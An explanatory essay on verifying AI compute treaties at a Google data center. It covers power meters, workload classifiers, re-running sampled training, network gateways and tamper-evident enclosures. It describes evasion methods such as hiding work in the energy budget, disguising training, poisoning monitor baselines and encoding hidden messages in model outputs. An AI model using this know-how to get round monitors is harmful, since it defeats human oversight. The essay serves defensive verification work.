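Suppose a larger site than the one in Iowa draws a steady 100 MW for 90 days, and cooling and other building equipment add 10% to what the computers use. The computers then get about 91 MW. If each AI chip draws 1.4 kW, including its share of the server's power, the site has about 65,000 chips. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and averages 40% of that, the same pace as the example chip, then over 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) the site would do 65,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶, or about 2 × 10²⁶ operations.

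The verifier can compare this total with what the developer declared. But an error of 5% would be 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for extra duties, so a whole training run of that size could fit within the margin of error.

Very little of the error would come from the meter. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) puts the accuracy of the best billing meters at 0.1%, and of other common classes at 0.2% or 0.5%. The assumptions about the chips are much less certain. According to Parshall, an Nvidia server with eight H100s is rated at about 1.28 kW per chip but draws only about 1 kW per chip in practice. If the verifier used 1 kW instead of 1.4, the same meter reading would imply about 91,000 chips and 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations.

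Inspectors could settle that question by counting the chips and metering a few racks. The 40% utilization figure is harder to check, because how much the chips are used is what the verifier wants to find out. At full use, 65,000 chips could do 5 × 10²⁶ operations in the same 90 days.

### Hiding work in the same electricity bill

Extra work normally takes extra electricity, so a developer who used the other 60% would expect it to show on the meter. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how far a cheating developer could avoid this. Their answer depends on the energy used per operation, which varies with the number format, the chip's voltage and the numbers themselves. Multiplying by zero, for example, takes less energy because it switches fewer transistors. On an Nvidia A100, the most energy-intensive operations they measured took about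 25 times as much energy as the least intensive. Even within one 16-bit format, the energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule).

If a developer declares work that should use 2 picojoules per operation but runs it on numbers that require only 1, it can use the other picojoule for undeclared work without exceeding the expected meter reading. The least energy-intensive hidden operations in the study used about half a picojoule each, so two could run for every declared one.

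Kimpson and colleagues express how much hidden work a chip could do as a share of its full-speed capacity in the declared format. With a power meter and a check on the declared format, the upper limit is 1.16, which exceeds 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. That limit assumes the worst case on every point at once, but in a real test they hid work equal to 0.41 of a chip's capacity without using more energy than an honest run.

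The limit falls as the verifier learns more:

| What the verifier also knows or assumes | Most work a cheat could hide, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as a real language model's | 0.071 |
| The chip was busy throughout, so its background power was not that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

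Each row includes the assumptions of the rows above it. The second row also assumes that the verifier knows the chip's clock speed. Without that knowledge, the limit stays near 1. No method of checking the clock from outside is ready, though an antenna beside the rack might detect it.

In the 100 MW example, the chips run at 40% of capacity, so a 5% error in the work done is 2% of the site's full capacity. That is about a third of the lowest figure in the table, 0.059. An error that large would let the site hide roughly 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the EU threshold. The comparison is only a rough guide, because the measurements come from A100s and the researchers don't offer a version for a whole site. Still, a 5% margin looks optimistic for a verifier who has only a power meter.

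### Telling training from other work

A treaty might restrict training but let Google keep answering customers' questions with finished models (inference). The verifier would then need to know what kind of work the chips were doing. A classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples, can often tell from power and other readings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports 95% accuracy at recognizing AI training across ten model designs. But nobody was trying to fool that classifier, and in April 2026 the survey found no systematic tests against an operator who disguised the work.

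Several research teams have since run such tests. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings, including temperature, power and memory use, that Nvidia chips supply once a second. Their classifier was about 98% accurate, but it caught only 43% of training when it was disguised in the way that was hardest to detect. The method also relies on the operator's own software to report the readings, and a dishonest operator could replay old ones.

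Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a probe that a verifier could own. They clamped it around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current 10 million times a second. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, using five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Training is easiest to recognize when the chip updates the model, because the update is mostly limited by memory speed and the power briefly dips.

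They then disguised the training in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. The classifier still caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, even when it had no examples of that disguise to learn from. For the fourth, they trained only a small add-on to the model and mixed this with ordinary inference. The classifier caught 48% to 88% of this training, depending on the model, and adding a rule to detect the dip raised that to at least 98%.

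If a monitor learns from examples of cheating, the verifier has to guess how the developer will cheat. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded a GPU doing only its declared work and flagged anything that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of inference, some only five seconds long, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

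The weak point of this method is that the verifier has to make the recordings on the developer's chips, and the developer could secretly train a model at the same time. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 that set the alarm level, the monitor completely missed the best-hidden training run. It didn't raise any extra alarms on declared work, so the verifier would have had no warning. Inspectors would need to control what runs during the recordings. They should also test the monitor regularly with training they have disguised themselves, because obvious training still set off the alarm and so wouldn't reveal the problem.

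Putting a probe on each of 50,000 TPUs would take a lot of equipment. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for training with a single meter on the whole site. In a typical large run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls with this cycle. Two readings a second are enough to track it. In simulations, their program detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings.

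Of the eight disguises simulated, only varying the amount of work between pauses worked well. The strongest version escaped detection in 73% of five-minute stretches, but the program still caught at least 87% of those runs within a day. The disguise also made learning less efficient, so in a small test the developer needed 93% more computing to train an equally good model.

| Study | Sensor | No disguise | Hardest disguise tested | Tested on |
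|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own readings | 98% accuracy | 43% caught | Nine types of Nvidia GPU |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one chip's power cables | 97% accuracy | 48–88% caught, or at least 98% with the extra rule | One H200 |
| Kimpson | The same kind of probe, compared with declared work | All training flagged | At least 99.9% of hidden training flagged | One H200 running a small model |
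| Kimpson and colleagues | One meter for the site | At least 96% caught | At least 87% caught within a day | Simulated power readings |

These are good results for a year's work, but none of them comes from a real data center. Kimpson's test also left out the add-on disguise that had caused problems for the earlier classifiers. Google might be able to hide the rhythm more easily by installing batteries that smooth out the site's power use, which data centers may want anyway to protect the grid. The verifier would then have to put its meter between the batteries and the chips.

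An alarm from Kimpson's monitor shows only that a chip did something Google had not declared, which could be an innocent mistake rather than cheating. It should lead to questions and perhaps an inspection, as an anomaly does under nuclear safeguards.

### Re-running samples of declared work

Scher and Thiergart describe a more direct check called compute accounting. The developer keeps a record of what its chips did, and the verifier confirms the record. The developer then has to show that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden training run. One way to confirm the record is to repeat parts of the work in a data center that both sides trust.

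Suppose Google trains a model for 90 days, saves a copy every hour, and sends the verifier a hash of each copy so that Google can't rewrite the record later. Afterwards, the verifier picks some hours at random. For each hour, Google supplies the copy saved at the start, the data and the code. The trusted data center repeats the hour's training and compares the result with the next saved copy.

A 90-day run has 2,160 hours. If the records for 5% of those hours were false, a random sample of 59 hours would have a 95% chance of including at least one false record. Repeating 59 hours means redoing 2.7% of the work. For a run on 65,000 chips, the trusted data center would need about 1,800 chips for another 90 days. That is expensive, but major powers that signed a treaty could afford it.

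Re-running the declared work confirms that it happened, but not that the data center did nothing else. Baker and colleagues therefore combine re-running with power meters and check whether the declared work accounts for the site's expected total. They also warn that a developer might write code or data to pass these checks. For example, Google could declare a pointless training run that was easy to repeat, to account for hours it had spent on something else. No test can reliably catch this yet.

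Repeating a computation exactly is also difficult. Chips round off their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and the differences can grow during training. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that inference results can be identical to the last bit if the hardware, software and batch size are the same. To repeat Google's work that closely, the trusted data center would need TPUs, and the verifier would again depend on chips that Google designed.

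Cankaya and colleagues suggest two ways around this. The verifier could emulate the chip's arithmetic in software, or it could use the untrusted chips but control everything that goes in and out of them. In the second case, inspectors should keep Google's recorded answer on a separate machine, so that a rigged TPU would have no answer to copy and would have to do the calculation.

Finding a data center that both sides trust may be the hardest part. The data center would hold Google's code and models, and Scher and Thiergart call this kind of shared facility "a tall order".

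### Taps on the network

A verifier could tap the links between the data center and the outside world, or the links between the chips. The outside links are fewer and easier to find, but tapping them doesn't reveal training, because the distinctive traffic of a training run stays on the internal network (*How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). A tap on the outside links can still make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building.

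Cankaya and colleagues have designed a gateway for this. Every link to the outside world would pass through it, and it would handle each packet of data in four steps:

1. It overwrites any part of the packet's header that could carry a hidden message, and it sends packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one.
2. It hashes the packet's contents, usually in groups, and gives the verifier only the hashes.
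3. Google stores the contents.
4. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and Google has to supply the matching contents to a secure facility, which checks that they came from declared work.

The sample doesn't have to grow with the traffic. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one, whether the site had sent a million records or a trillion.

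The gateway has to keep up with a typical link at the edge of a data center, which carries 100 gigabits a second and can mean millions of packets a second. Other engineers have built equipment that cleans packet headers at this speed, but the full gateway is still a design. The researchers' software simulation ran at 39 megabits a second, about 2,500 times too slow. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

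The biggest remaining leak is in the AI's answers. Models generate words partly at random, and a developer could use that randomness to encode a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that even with re-running, about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word) could slip through. If each of the 50,000 TPUs in Iowa produced 2,000 tokens a second, the leak would total 10 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in just over nine days. Making inference exactly repeatable would stop most of this leak.

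Google might not need to take the model out. It could use the model inside the site, for example to help design a better one, and send out only the conclusions.

Taps between the chips would give much better evidence, because they would capture the numbers that the chips exchange during training. Baker and colleagues list two unsolved problems: how to design suitable taps, and how to tell from the data that a cluster ran only its declared work.

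A cruder method might be ready sooner. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the speed of the connections between groups of chips. Each group of 128, for example, could have fast internal links but only a slow link to the rest of the site. The slow link could carry a chatbot's answers but not the huge updates that a large training run exchanges. Inspectors could check the cables and switches without reading any code. The 50,000 TPUs in Iowa would make about 390 such groups. The speed limit would suit a site that Google had declared for inference only, but it would be useless where Google was allowed to train.

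### A separate processor sealed in with the chip

FlexHEG, the design with a security processor and a tamper-proof enclosure, falls between on-chip and off-chip monitoring. Building it into new AI chips would take years. Petrie and Aarne also consider ways to add the processor to servers that already exist:

- It could go in a spare slot, such as one meant for a storage drive, and read the AI chip's memory from there.
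- It could replace the network card, so that data going to and from other servers passed through it.
- It could replace the small controller that manages the server's hardware.

The spare slot is probably the easiest to use but the least secure, because the data passes through other components and a skilled attacker could fake it.

If the verifier only wants to check past use, Petrie and Aarne think the enclosure only needs to show whether someone has opened it. Google might open a few enclosures unnoticed, but inspectors who examined a random sample would probably discover tampering with thousands. The enclosure needs to disable the chip only if Google has made promises about future use, because Google could otherwise break the seal and ignore those promises.

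In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne mentioned a prototype that measures power and set 2027 as the target for large-scale use. Their rough guess is that developers would accept an extra cost of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% with strong political support. If the chips in Iowa cost $30,000 each, 5% would be $1,500 per chip, or $75 million in total.

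### Google's chips in Google's buildings

Some of this is harder when the developer operates its own fleet. The power studies that tested real hardware all used Nvidia chips, which anyone can rent or buy and many outsiders have measured. The verifier would have to repeat those measurements on TPUs, perhaps in a willing customer's data center. It would also depend on Google's figures for the chip's speed and power use, and false figures would invalidate the energy account.

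Monitoring the network would also be difficult because Google links TPUs to one another with its own interconnect, whereas Cankaya and colleagues designed their gateway for Ethernet, a public standard. Anyone building a tap for Google's links would need the company's description of how they work, and the verifier would then have to confirm that the description was complete.

In other respects, Google would be easier to monitor than many small buyers. It has one management to negotiate with, and its chips are in large sites with a limited number of power lines. A dozen inspectors could learn one site well but could not visit every company that owns a few hundred GPUs.

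Monitors at the declared sites would not detect a secret site, but one large enough to be useful would be hard to hide. Under the assumptions used in the energy account, another 50,000 TPUs would draw about 77 MW, and Parshall writes that satellites can readily find facilities above about 10 MW. *How to Catch a GPU* cautions, however, that a 10 MW load looks much like other industrial loads and that an operator could generate its own power.

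Google could also hide the chips behind a factory's electricity meter. Parshall assumes the extra load would go unnoticed only if the factory used at least five times as much power as the chips, so hiding 77 MW would require a factory that uses at least 385 MW. Only about fifty US industrial sites average even 150 MW, so inspectors could visit all of them.

### Who holds the monitors' keys

A verifier that monitors the data center instead of the chip still faces the problem of who holds the keys. A power meter signs the readings it sends with a key. If Google knew that key, it could report 50 MW instead of 100, just as it could report 306 hours instead of 612. So Google can't be the only one to make, install or repair the meter.

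But a meter is much simpler than a TPU, and both sides can take sample meters apart. Google and the verifier could also each install their own meter, with its own key, on the same cable and compare the readings. Parshall examined data from two meters on either side of a transformer at Caltech. Each was rated accurate to 0.5%, but they agreed to within about 0.02% of the load. If one side falsified its readings by even 1%, the other would notice. The disagreement wouldn't show who was lying, but an inspector with a third meter could find out.

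Cankaya and colleagues apply the same idea to the network, so that neither side has to trust a processor the other made. A passive optical splitter, a simple component that divides a beam of light, gives each side a copy of a signal. The verifier's processor calculates the hashes, and Google checks its copy to make sure nothing else leaves the building. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the gateway needs.

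Even if the meters agree, they miss any power that arrives by another route. Google could run a cable around them or start a generator on the roof. Inspectors would therefore have to trace the wiring, seal the access points and come back to check them, all of which is ordinary work for electricians.

Google could also fairly object that a sensitive enough sensor can be used to spy on it. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered the design and weights of AI models from physical signals such as a chip's magnetic field. A probe that takes 10 million readings a second could put trade secrets at serious risk, while a site meter that takes two readings a second would reveal far less. If the verifier needed the faster probes, the recordings could stay in a locked room at the site, and only the alarms would be sent out.

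### What staff could tell inspectors

Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programs and staff interviews, which need no keys or sensors, among their six ways to verify an agreement. They consider both fairly simple, with plenty of precedents, and think whistleblower programs could start right away.

How well these methods work depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are. Suppose each person who knows has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it that year is about 10% if five people know and about 64% if 50 do.

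Off-chip monitoring makes it more likely that cheating would require many people. A few firmware engineers might be enough to falsify the chips' hour count. If Google also had to fool a power meter and a network tap, it would need help from electricians, network technicians and probably the guards. Some of them might not depend on the AI project for their careers, and any of them could become a witness.

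Inspectors could interview randomly chosen staff separately and compare their answers. A technician who doesn't know what the firmware does may still remember installing an unusual cable. Baker and colleagues warn that accomplices may lie well, and that better lie detection technology could be abused.

Whistleblowers need a safe way to report outside the company. Volkswagen employees objected internally to the defeat device, but managers overruled them. A regulator could offer Google's staff a confidential channel, legal protection and perhaps a reward. To protect trade secrets, the channel could accept only reports about breaches of the agreement. Under a treaty, the employee's own government might be helping to break the agreement, and the employee could then put little trust in its promise of protection.
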